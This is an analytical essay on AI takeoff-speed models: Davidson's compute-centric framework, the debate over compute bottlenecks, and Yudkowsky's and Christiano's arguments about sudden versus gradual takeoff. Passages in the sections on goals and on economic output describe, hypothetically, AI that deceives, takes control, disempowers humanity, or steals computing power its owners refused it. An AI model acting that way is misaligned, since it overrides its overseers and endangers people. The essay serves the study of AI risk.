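The time from AGI to superintelligence depends on what counts as superintelligence. In his 2023 report, Davidson suggested using the year when the world can run 10 billion AGIs as a sign that their collective abilities significantly exceed humanity's. This threshold measures the quantity of AI more than its quality.

Davidson and Houlden gave an example that includes both, citing an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of the effect of a millionfold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress at recent rates. A developer might go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million AIs that think 120 times as fast. Each of the new AIs would be about three times as far above a top expert as a top expert is above a typical one.

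Davidson and Houlden describe another method, used by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group relied less on r and more on estimates of how long human researchers would take to build superhuman AI without AI's help. It then estimated that AI would speed up this work 5-fold once AI could match the best human programmers and 417-fold once AI could match the best human researchers in every part of their work.

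The group's median forecast was that a superintelligent AI researcher would arrive eight months after the superhuman programmer. Such a researcher would exceed the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and a typical researcher at a leading AI company. The group expected AI to be superintelligent in every cognitive field five months later. The forecast depends heavily on research judgment, because much of the difference between a 5-fold and a 417-fold speed-up comes from choosing and designing experiments well.

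Davidson and Houlden converted these 13 months into roughly ten years of AI progress at recent rates. By that rough conversion, their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median. This suggests that reaching superintelligence in every field would probably take more than a year if hardware stays fixed, whereas in 2023 Davidson had expected it to take less than a year. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, since they start and end at different points and computing power would probably keep growing in practice.

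Erdil and Barnett, however, doubted that a software-only explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, according to Davidson and Houlden. If they are right, software could improve tenfold in a short time and still leave AI well short of what either forecast calls superintelligence.

### The need for experiments

The main objection to a software-only explosion applies the weak-links argument to AI research. Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. If extra thinking can't make up for a lack of experiments, a huge number of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

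Davidson illustrated the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He described labor and computing power with a formula equivalent to an elasticity of substitution σ of about 0.83. If both start with equal weight, unlimited labor can raise research output by at most

2^(σ/(1−σ)) = 2^5 = 32 times

He rounded this to 30. Software progress at 30 times its usual pace would still be extraordinary, so a bottleneck this strong would limit an explosion without making it harmless. With σ at 0.5, however, the pace could at most double. Epoch AI, which had raised the same objection, said it knew of no good estimate of the bottleneck's strength.

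In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) first work out what an explosion on fixed hardware requires once AI can replace human researchers. As in Roodman's model, φ describes how research productivity changes as technology advances, and the exponent λ allows for duplicated work. γ is the weight of computing power in research.

| Labor and computing power in research | Condition for an explosion |
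|---|---|
| Easy to substitute (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| Intermediate (σ equal to 1) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Hard to substitute (σ below 1) | φ > 1 |

The first condition is the same as r being above one, which is consistent with the evidence. The last is much harder to meet, because if φ were above one, progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible. Davidson and Houlden assumed the intermediate case, in which fixed computing power reduces the value of extra researchers but never absolutely limits what they can achieve.

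Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff during those years. If a company responds by buying much more computing power per employee, that suggests one can easily replace the other. By this measure, σ was 2.58, and an explosion would be possible.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest AI models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even though computing power got cheaper. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

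The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research computing was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This especially weakens the second estimate, because a fixed ratio assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The staff figures also include people who do no research.

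Eth and Davidson replied to the objection by pointing out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. The same chips could therefore run more experiments as software improved. That helps if an experiment of a given size remains useful. But if developers use the better algorithms to build more advanced models, and have to test new ideas on models nearly as advanced, each relevant test needs as much chip time as before. Whitfill and Wu noted that, in their second version, better algorithms increase the effective compute of experiments and of the largest training runs by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change.

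AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments. If they could reliably predict the results of a large training run from a run one-thousandth the size, they could run a thousand times as many tests. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to get steadily better at drawing conclusions from small tests, because a single improvement would not remove the bottleneck in the model.

The historical evidence is mixed. The ratio of researchers to computing power has varied enormously without either becoming a hard limit, which suggests that a shortage of computing power alone wouldn't stop progress. But Davidson and Houlden acknowledged that companies with more computing power still couldn't run more experiments at the scale of their largest models, because those models had grown too. The compute bottleneck is therefore a serious objection if important ideas can be tested only at that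 scale, but a much weaker one if small experiments are usually enough.

### More tasks and cheaper work

The models so far measure AI's contribution to research with a single number, so enough copies of a weak AI can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

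Tadepalli separated progress in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both must improve quickly for an explosion to occur. If AI can do 90% of tasks but the available chips supply only as much labor as the human staff, total research output can at most double. If computing power is unlimited but people must still do the remaining 10%, output can rise at most about 370-fold with Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of 0.61.

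Each kind of progress has its own r, and both values must be above one. For efficiency, Tadepalli divided the growth rate of what AI can do with a given amount of computing power (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth rate of staff at AI companies (about 2.4-fold a year). With both expressed as continuously compounded rates, r is 1.07.

Capability was harder to measure because there is no complete public list of AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Tadepalli used these measurements and estimated, from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, that each doubling of the length AI can handle lets it take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. After attributing 46% of the recent growth in task length to software,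 Tadepalli got an r of 3.45 for capability.

Both conditions held in 49% of simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warned that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. With the central estimates, a cut of about 6% in the returns to efficiency would prevent an explosion in the model.

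Other researchers' central estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 4, according to Tadepalli's comparison. Ho and Whitfill, for example, estimated 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision. Most of these estimates concern how efficiently developers can train AI. Tadepalli was more interested in how efficiently they can run it, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support.

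The rate of efficiency growth accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. One estimate, based on the falling price of running AI models that score equally well on a science test, implies that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year, which on its own would give an r of about 1.4. Another study attributed most of the improvement in training between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefits depend on scale. The gains that did not depend on scale came to only 9% a year, which would give an r of about 0.1 and rule out an explosion.

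That figure is probably too low for a company that already has a huge stock of chips, since the company could still discover algorithms that work well at that scale. But the figure supports Davidson and Houlden's decision to lower r for fixed hardware, and suggests that they may not have lowered it enough. Tadepalli's method also has the weakness that Erdil and colleagues found with Stockfish. It divides one growth rate by another and assumes that both have been steady, although staff numbers have surged since late 2022 and the data on running costs cover a different period.

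Tadepalli's model also excludes complete automation, which is where Davidson and Houlden start. People always keep some share of the tasks, though that share can become very small. The model treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task only as more efficient, so it leaves out much of what drives the *AI 2027* forecast. It also omits computing power for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, progress could stall even when AI gets better and cheaper fast enough to meet both of Tadepalli's conditions.

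## Which parts of the earlier arguments did the models translate?

Davidson presented his 2023 model partly as a version of Yudkowsky's argument. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, he listed five ways to look at his conclusions, starting with the most useful. The third was "IEM but with quantitative predictions", referring to Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he was a little more modest, describing the work as "one possible quantitative framework" for Yudkowsky's paper and acknowledging that Yudkowsky might disagree with his reading of it.

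The claim is mostly right about the feedback loop but less accurate about intelligence itself, which the model replaces with the amount of work machines can do.

### Returns, recalcitrance and research

In an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson picked out three of Yudkowsky's ideas: Moore's law would go faster if researchers ran on chips, better algorithms matter a great deal, and greater intelligence brings large returns. For the first two, he used data on how much hardware and software improve as research accumulates and an economic model in which machines gradually take over that research. For the third, he used correlations between brain size, IQ and productivity, and evidence that larger AI models need less thinking time to get the same result.

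The comparison also works for many of Good's and Bostrom's ideas:

| Earlier idea | Closest counterpart in the models | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Good's machine that designs better machines | AI that takes over a growing share of research tasks | Many systems share the work with people, and none has to surpass everyone |
| Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment | Returns to software research, r | Researchers can estimate r from data, but it measures efficiency, not intelligence |
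| Yudkowsky's researchers who run on ever faster chips | Automated hardware research | Physical equipment limits the speedup |
| Bostrom's optimization power | Research effort from people, machines and equipment | Very little |
| Bostrom's recalcitrance | Research needed for each further improvement | It follows a fixed formula |
| Higher quality of intelligence | More AI workers, or faster ones | Quality counts as extra quantity |
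| The goals of a superintelligence | None | The models leave them out |

The Moore's law example changes little in translation. In Yudkowsky's version, where research never gets harder, computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. With Davidson's figure of five for the returns to hardware research, each doubling of computation per dollar needs 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, times as much research as the one before. Since each doubling also doubles the machine labor available, the next takes 57% as long, instead of 50%. If the first still takes 18 months, the explosion comes after about 42 months, so the growing difficulty of research delays it by only six months. In Davidson's model, shortages of equipment and the time it takes to bring new chips into production are much bigger obstacles.

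Bostrom's recalcitrance also has an exact counterpart if software efficiency S stands in for intelligence. As before, S = Q^r, where Q is all the research done so far. Recalcitrance is the research needed to raise S by one unit:

R = S^(1/r − 1) / r

It is constant if r equals one, falls as S grows if r is above one, and rises if r is below one. If the system does all its own research, these cases give exponential, hyperbolic and slowing growth, as in Bostrom's equation.

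The formula also reconciles Bostrom's expectation that recalcitrance would fall or hold steady around human level with economists' finding that ideas get harder to find. At Davidson's r of 1.25, each doubling of S lowers recalcitrance by about 13%, yet the next doubling takes 74% more research than the last. Each doubling adds twice as many units of S as the one before, so it takes more research in total even though each unit takes less.

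Yudkowsky's k matches r less closely. The process dies out if k is below one, but software keeps improving without limit if r is below one, though more and more slowly. A model can therefore have no accelerating explosion and still produce nothing like the fizzle that Yudkowsky described.

### The argument from chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky drew part of his evidence for high returns from the evolution that separated humans from chimpanzees. He pointed out that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve as it approached the human level, the later step should have taken much longer. He called this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but he reached roughly the same conclusion in a longer analysis.

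Davidson accepted that the argument was about the returns to software research, but replied that it gives no value for r. It also does not show how long AI would take to go from its present usefulness in software research to doing all of it, or how fast software would then improve. He considered Yudkowsky's arguments compatible with takeoffs lasting from one to 30 years.

In a footnote, Davidson tried to supply the missing value himself. Yudkowsky had said that brains grew about fourfold over the period. Davidson supposed that the brain's "software" improved by the same factor, which in his model makes further improvement 4^(1/r) times as hard. If the difficulty less than doubled, r must be above 2, easily enough for an explosion. But other assumptions give very different results:

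| Improvement in the brain's software | Upper limit on the rise in difficulty | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Twofold | r is above 2 |
| Twofold | Twofold | r is above 1 |
| Fourfold | Tenfold | r is above 0.6 |
| Twofold | Tenfold | r is above 0.3 |

Yudkowsky's short version of the argument rules out only a tenfold rise, so r could still be above or below one. Davidson was right that the argument doesn't determine the size of r.

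He also found the evidence "fairly unconvincing", for a reason he took from Christiano. As human ancestors accumulated useful knowledge, the ability to learn from others became more valuable, so evolution may have selected for intelligence more strongly. In the model's terms, research effort may have increased, which would make fast progress weak evidence of high returns to each unit of effort.

Even an exact value of r would not give the length of the transition, which also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series takes about 3.4 times as long as the first doubling. The transition would then last about 3.4 hours if the first doubling took an hour, or 3.4 years if it took a year.

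The same is true of the nuclear reactor that Yudkowsky used to explain k. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge late. Without them, each round of the reaction would have taken less time, and the level would have doubled every tenth of a second even with the same return, k.

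Davidson thought this reactor was perhaps the closest Yudkowsky's paper came to an argument for a very quick transition, and he wanted someone to work out what would make AI behave similarly. But Yudkowsky had written in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy. He argued that the transition could be quick because an AI could improve itself without waiting for new chip factories. Davidson didn't address this directly in his reply, although his model does allow for rapid software progress on existing chips. Yudkowsky never estimated how long each round of improvement would take.

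Davidson's answer therefore refutes the claim that human evolution shows takeoff will last only days. It is a weaker objection to what Yudkowsky wrote, since he allowed for a takeoff lasting anywhere from seconds to years and gave the date of an explosion as an example of something people probably can't know.

Davidson uses the chimpanzee comparison to estimate the effective FLOP gap, and from that the length of the takeoff. People have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees. If chimpanzees could do fewer than 20% of cognitive tasks even if evolution had prepared them for those tasks, then tripling an AI model's size might be enough to take it from 20% of tasks to all of them. Training the larger model would take about ten times as much computation. At the pace Davidson expected after investors "wake up", a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, or about seven if help from AI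 shortens it as much as in his main scenario.

That would be a very fast takeoff by Davidson's standards, though it would still take much longer than days. He didn't rely on it because, like his comparison of brain size and IQ, it puts all abilities on a single scale.

### Smarter machines and more machines

Good defined his machine by the quality of its thinking. Davidson preferred to measure AI by the number of remote human workers needed to add the same value. His model can therefore treat a smarter AI as a larger workforce.

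He did account for quality when he estimated the chance of a software-only explosion. He put the chance at about 50% if better software only reduced the compute needed to run existing abilities. He raised it to about 85% to account for software that also makes AI more capable, then lowered it to his final 65% to allow for the limits of fixed hardware.

Davidson used brain size to convert quality into quantity. By his calculation, a 10% larger brain goes with about 30% higher productivity, and a brain twice as large would be about eight times as productive if the pattern held that far. If AI learned as efficiently as people do and researchers then doubled the efficiency of its learning algorithm, the same chips could train and run a model twice as large, which would produce eight times as much. Progress would keep accelerating as long as each doubling of efficiency took less than eight times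 as much effort as the last. In the computer vision data he used, each doubling took only about 27% more effort than the last.

Experiments with the board game Hex also suggested large gains from better-trained AI. Andy Jones found that with ten times as much training, an AI needed only one-fifteenth of the computation during play to get the same result. But Hex is a very simple setting, and the figure for brains is extrapolated from small differences between people.

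Tadepalli raised a deeper problem, that extra workers can't replace every kind of ability. Davidson expected some improvements to let AI do things it could not have done before, even with almost unlimited time to think. The share of tasks AI can do also stops at 100%, so once AI matches professionals at everything, the model can represent further progress only as more output. Good's argument is mostly about what happens after that point, when each machine can design a better one.

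### The years before human level

Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, partly because progress in the software loop speeds up fairly gradually after AGI, with each doubling taking at least half as long as the last. But if AI's output took a year to double just before AGI and a week just after it, progress would suddenly be 52 times as fast. Davidson concluded that a fast takeoff was more likely to begin during the transition to AGI than after it.

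This is a good reason to study the earlier period, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, who measured takeoff in ordinary time. With an r of 2, if the first doubling after AGI took a week, the entire series of doublings would be over in less than a month. The acceleration would be gradual by Davidson's standard but would still give people hardly any time to react.

Davidson expected the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI to take a month or less. His forecast of superintelligence within a year would probably count as a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definitions. Their views are therefore closer than a comparison of Davidson's three-year median with Bostrom's minutes, hours and days suggests.

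There was also a practical reason to look at the years before AI could automate all cognitive work. Davidson thought AI that capable could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to, so treaties, safety research and other precautions would have to come earlier.

### Tasks and economic output

Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so AI research counts for almost nothing in his main measure. He estimated that the world spent about $20 billion a year on AI software research, compared with roughly $50 trillion on all human labor. By that measure, an AI that did all of the AI software research and nothing else would do about 0.04% of the world's cognitive work, yet it could be enough to start the process that Good and Yudkowsky described.

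The model tracks research tasks separately from other tasks, but it ties the automation of both to the size of the largest training run, and the requirements for research are only slightly lower. So it doesn't fit a case in which AI becomes brilliant at AI research long before it is useful for much else.

Economic output is an even worse measure, though Roodman's model, Davidson's 2021 report and Christiano's test for a slow takeoff all rely on it. Davidson thought it useful because it tends to rise with military power and technological progress, but he warned that economic signs might appear only long after AI had become dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote most of the model's explanation in Davidson's introductory post, had already criticized GDP as a measure of takeoff for similar reasons.

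One reason for the delay is that new technologies such as computers and the internet typically take decades to affect growth noticeably. AI companies might also use their best systems for their own research instead of selling them. And in Davidson's model, increasing the number of AGIs from 100 billion to a trillion could increase output by much less than a factor of two because there isn't enough physical equipment.

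Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. The world economy ordinarily grows by about that much in a year, so national accounts might show little sign of the danger. He didn't put the chance higher because AI could add $3 trillion a year by performing only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected it to be able to perform more than 60% of them before it became that dangerous.

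This is a strong objection to treating slow growth as a sign of safety. It matters less for Davidson's main measure, which depends on what AI could do rather than how people use it. But that measure is much harder to observe than GDP.

### Goals and obstacles

Davidson's model can estimate when AI might automate 30% of research, but it can't predict when AI will understand its own situation, become superhuman at deception or be able to kill everyone if its goals conflict with ours. He studied takeoff largely because of such dangers. A faster takeoff leaves less time for warning signs and for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

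He distinguished between AI that shares human goals and AI that doesn't in his forecasts outside the model, but not in the simulation. If AI shared human goals, he expected that it would take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks in practice to more than 95%, because of regulation, caution and resistance from workers. If it didn't, its impact could grow very suddenly once AI systems realized they could take control.

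Yudkowsky also left most questions about goals out of his 2013 paper. He noted that whether a powerful AI was good or bad would depend on its goals, but treated this as a separate subject. The models therefore lose little of his growth argument by leaving out goals, though they separate it from the reason he cared about it.

The model also leaves out an AI's ability to act against obstacles, which was part of the growth argument. Yudkowsky noted that a pile of uranium won't push out a neutron-absorbing rod, but an AI might work around a limit placed on it, for instance by stealing computing power its owners had refused it. In Davidson's simulation, AI is a kind of labor. People decide how much to invest and how many chips to use, and the AI never tries to change their decisions. The last premise of Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, that an AI can turn its intellectual advantage into material power,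 has no counterpart in the model.

### Carl Shulman and other influences

The model resembles the older arguments partly because at least one person contributed to both. The researcher Carl Shulman wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether AI could improve itself very quickly. In the acknowledgements to his report, Davidson especially thanked Shulman "for introducing many of the core ideas".

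Davidson also thanked 27 people for feedback, including Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had defended the intelligence explosion argument with Anna Salamon in 2012. Others, such as Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec, were economists who study growth. The acknowledgements don't show which ideas came from whom, and the people thanked didn't necessarily agree with the result.

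Davidson doubled his estimate of the chance of a large jump in AI progress around human level, from about 3% to 6%, because of an argument from Soares about the transition from chimpanzees to humans.

Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky seems to have published an assessment of the finished model, but Yudkowsky has strongly criticized Cotra's forecast, which the model builds on. In the discussion under the December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he summarized his earlier reply to Cotra as saying that her premises were "clearly false". If he had to say which way she was wrong, he thought her dates were too late.

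Davidson's model keeps her central premise, that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Yudkowsky's objection would therefore also apply to Davidson's dates and his estimate of the effective FLOP gap, which depends partly on that amount. It doesn't affect the returns to research, the part of the model closest to Yudkowsky's own paper.

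## Is gradual takeoff a finding of the models or an assumption?

Davidson's 2023 model can't show whether AI progress will include a sudden jump, because he assumed that it won't. The model estimates how fast a takeoff without jumps would be. In his summary, published by Open Philanthropy, he lists continuous improvement as an assumption, and the first of his five ways to look at the conclusions starts with that condition: "If takeoff is fully continuous, it could be pretty fast."

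### A smooth curve by construction

In the simulation, effective compute can grow only a little in each step, and a smooth curve converts it into the share of tasks AI can do. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the effective FLOP gap determines the whole curve. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds more tasks than the last, and going from about 1% of tasks to 20% takes half as many orders of magnitude as going from 20% to 100%. In the best-guess scenario, AI can therefore do about 1% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute it needs to do 20%.

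Because the model counts every new idea only as a saving in computation, a new kind of AI can't disturb the curve either.

Takeoff could look like a jump if AGI needed only slightly more effective compute than AI that can do a fifth of tasks. At the pace Davidson expected after the "wake-up", about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, AI would cross a gap of 14% in a month. If help from AI made progress 2.5 times as fast, AI would cross a gap of 40% in that time. But the gap is an input too, and Davidson's range for it starts at a factor of ten.

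The median of about three years is still a real result, because smoothness alone would also allow a takeoff that lasts a century.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden takeoff in a 2018 blog post. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in one year, and would double in eight years before it first doubled in two. He called this a slow takeoff, although output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about six times as fast as today.

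The test compares each doubling time with the ones before it, and a takeoff fails it if growth speeds up too abruptly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for historical precedents for such a speedup. Davidson reports that it found one plausible case, around the agricultural revolution, when the doubling time may have fallen by more than a factor of four. In 2017, Christiano expected each doubling to take about half as long as the last. Davidson thought there was at least a 20% chance of a drop in doubling time of more than a factor of eight at some point, though he also found it plausible that no drop would exceed a factor of two.

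Christiano mainly argued that someone will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. If incredibly powerful AI can make the economy grow by 100% a year, the earlier AI might make it grow by 50%. He thought the gap between them would probably last years, not months or decades. Weaker AI would therefore have already transformed the world by the time the strongest AI arrived.

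He also had a reason to expect weaker systems to be useful. Developers constantly try to build the most useful AI they can, which requires trade-offs, for example between a system that can do many things and one that is fast and cheap. With so many people working on these trade-offs, the best available combination should improve gradually. A system that began to improve itself would be competing with all the people and weaker AI already working on the same improvements.

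Christiano didn't find a slow takeoff reassuring. Governments would have time to see what was coming and researchers could test safety methods on real systems, but it would all take only a few years, and he thought people could easily fail to prepare. He also pointed out that a slow takeoff means more change sooner, because AI starts to transform the world before it becomes superintelligent.

### Continuous but fast

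Davidson accepted Christiano's argument that a slightly weaker AI always comes first, but thought it showed only that takeoff is continuous. The weaker AI could come a year earlier or a second earlier. If AI went smoothly from its abilities in 2023 to AGI within a month, the doubling time of world output could fall from 24 years to one, which would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

This is a fair objection to the argument from weaker systems. Christiano's estimate that the gap would last years needs separate evidence about how quickly AI improves, and Davidson tried to supply that evidence with his model.

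A simple example from the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how much the result depends on the rate of improvement. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is what people produce plus what AI produces, and AI's output triples every year. If people's output also grows by 3% a year, the economy develops like this:

| Year | AI's output as a share of people's | Growth of total output over the next year |
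|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 6% |
| 1 | 4% | 11% |
| 2 | 12% | 24% |
| 3 | 34% | 53% |
| 4 | 100% | 101% |

Total output rises 2.2-fold in the first four years, and the first one-year doubling begins around the end of that period. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition, even though annual growth goes from 6% to 100% in that time. If AI's output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only about 12% as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about a quarter in the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast, although the output curve is smooth in both cases.

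In 74% of Davidson's simulations, output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. In only 47%, it doubles over eight years before it first doubles within two. With the lower training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the figures are 49% and 32%. Christiano's full prediction, which includes both conditions, therefore fails in more than half of the simulations, although none of them contains a jump.

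Davidson compared two simple economies to explain where the speed comes from. In one, machines are useless without people to operate them, so output is the smaller of capital K and labor L. In the other, machines can replace people, so output is K + L. With ten units of capital and one of labor, output is 1 in the first economy and 11 in the second. If the switch takes 50 years, output grows by about 5% a year, but if it takes a day, output rises elevenfold in that day.

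A very fast takeoff thus requires both a quick switch to full automation and, soon afterward, enough capital to replace people many times over. Davidson found that there is almost always enough computing power to meet the second requirement, since the chips needed to train AGI could also run billions of copies of it. The length of the switch matters more. In his model it depends heavily on the effective FLOP gap, and the evidence about the size of that gap is weak.

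Davidson also had another model, which puts AI's ability on a single scale and gives a takeoff of six months to two years. In this model, AI that can do a fifth of people's work is already close to doing all of it. He preferred his main model because AI will probably surpass people at some tasks long before others, and this unevenness lengthens takeoff.

AI took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and checkers, according to AI Impacts, which is evidence against the shorter estimate and also against Davidson's three-year median. To explain the difference, Davidson suggested that investment in game-playing AI had grown more slowly, that AI hadn't helped to build it, and that the range of abilities is much narrower among professional players than among all players. All three explanations are reasonable, but he called the subject very important for further research.

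Even a continuous takeoff can include an abrupt change of pace. In the earlier case, where AI's output takes a year to double just before AGI and a week just after it, output rises by about 5% in the last four weeks before AGI and sixteenfold in the next four. The growth rate jumps, though output itself stays continuous. Someone who watched only the level of output would get very little warning, so continuity on its own is a weak guarantee that people will have time to react.

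### How likely is a jump?

Davidson estimated the chance of a substantial discontinuity separately from the model. He defined it as a single jump of more than ten years of progress at previous rates. At the pace in Cotra's forecast, ten years of progress is about three orders of magnitude of effective compute, so such a jump would cross most of Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives his calculation in four steps:

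1. AI Impacts studied 38 technological trends and found substantial discontinuities in 20 of them, or about 50%.
2. The group had gone looking for discontinuities, so its sample overstates how common they are. Davidson divided by four, which gives about 12%.
3. General intelligence covers a very broad range of abilities, recent AI progress had been continuous, and a jump need not come just before AGI. He divided by four again and got about 3%.
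4. He doubled this to about 6% because of Soares's argument about chimpanzees and humans.

The first figure is a count, but the others depend on Davidson's judgment. If he had divided by two each time instead of four, the result would have been 25%, and if he had divided by eight, less than 2%. He called the result a rough estimate based on an outside view. It is useful mainly because it shows which considerations he thought mattered.

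His other reasons for a low figure were that jumps are rare in software and tend to occur in narrow areas. Progress at a single game such as Go can be uneven, but it is smoother across all games and smoother still across the whole of AI. He also thought Christiano and AI Impacts had strong replies to the specific arguments for a jump, and that nobody had rebutted those replies well in the four years since.

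Jumps were also the main reason Davidson raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 15% in the simulations to about 25% in his own forecast. The increase is larger than one would expect from the 6%, but a jump worth less than ten years of progress could also bring takeoff below a year, especially if the gap was already small.

Davidson agreed that takeoff could last only days, provided that AI went within days from doing less than 20% of the cognitive work in software research to doing all of it, and that a shortage of computing power did not slow it down. He supposed that about 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, and that a developer could run ten million AGIs as good as those researchers. He put the speedup at a thousandfold, but his numbers give 500-fold, which still means a doubling every day and a half.

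### Yudkowsky's case against smooth progress

Yudkowsky rejected the assumption on which both Cotra's forecast and Davidson's model depend. In a dialogue published in late 2021, he compared Cotra's method with Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast, which used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use their resources too differently for such forecasts to work. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI in the year computers could first draw 20 watts.

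In his view, the computation needed for AGI depends mostly on what researchers know. It might be impossibly large with one decade's methods, and then a new method might reduce it to an amount that a laboratory's existing chips can supply. An average rate of improvement in algorithms would hide this sudden drop. If the missing idea came late, enough chips would already exist, and AI abilities could rise as fast as people could put the idea to use.

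Some of Davidson's own evidence supports this picture. Christiano and Carl Shulman had commissioned a comparison between Fritz, a chess program from 1998, and the 2021 version of Stockfish. Stockfish could match Fritz with about a hundredth of the computation at the lower of two levels of computing power, and with about one five-hundredth at a level a hundred times higher. But Fritz would have needed more than ten billion times as much computation as Stockfish to play as well.

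So the better algorithm is worth a factor of between 100 and ten billion, depending on whether one measures the compute it saves on old tasks or the new tasks it can do. Effective compute represents both with a single number. Davidson acknowledged this problem, noting that the first algorithm to achieve something new often uses orders of magnitude less computation than any earlier algorithm would have needed, which doesn't fit a model where requirements halve every couple of years. He wrote that a better account of software progress might imply that 10^36 FLOP would not have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms.

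That is a serious weakness in the concept of effective compute, but it isn't evidence of a jump. Chess programs improved a little at a time over the 23 years between Fritz and Stockfish, so a huge difference between old and new methods can be the sum of many small steps. An argument for a sudden takeoff requires a single very large step.

Christiano said he knew of no economically important problem where a single new algorithm had brought a hundredfold speedup on the cases people already cared about. Learning that such speedups were common would probably change his mind, and even one example would make him more sympathetic to the other side. He thought they were missing because people soon find the big improvements to problems that matter. Large gains are more likely to remain undiscovered in neglected areas, and he saw AI becoming one of the least neglected in the world.

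Yudkowsky was less confident that markets and researchers find everything valuable so quickly, and much of his disagreement with Christiano in their late 2021 takeoff debate was about this. A jump is plausible if important secrets can go unnoticed until a small group finds them, but if thousands of well-funded people are already searching, each discovery will probably be small compared with what others have just found.

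They also disagreed about the economy. Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, because the effects come sooner relative to superintelligence, while people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect them later relative to the present. He also did not expect world output to double over four years before superintelligence, since AI could become extremely dangerous before regulators and businesses let it transform the economy.

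Davidson partly agreed with this last point, since he also expected economic effects to lag behind dangerous abilities. A takeoff can therefore fail Christiano's test even if AI's abilities improve smoothly, so failing it would not prove Yudkowsky right about jumps.

The remaining argument is usually based on a comparison with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet humans do science and chimpanzees don't, so a modest change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Davidson reported that people at Yudkowsky's institute expected something similar in AI, a rapid transition from "shallow" systems that contribute little to science to "deep" systems that can do nearly all of it. In his terms, they expected a small effective FLOP gap.

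Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science. If it had, a few changes might have made them much better at it long before their brains reached human size. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so they should find such changes early. He admitted that the reply is weaker for the comparison between an average person and John von Neumann, whose brains were about the same size, because evolution has come closer to selecting people for technological ability.

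His reply shows that a sharp change in evolution need not mean a sharp change in AI. But it doesn't show that useful partial versions of scientific ability exist, and if they don't, developers will have nothing to select until most of the parts are in place. This seems to be the best argument for a jump, and Davidson may have been right to double his estimate because of it, though the argument alone isn't enough to derive a probability.

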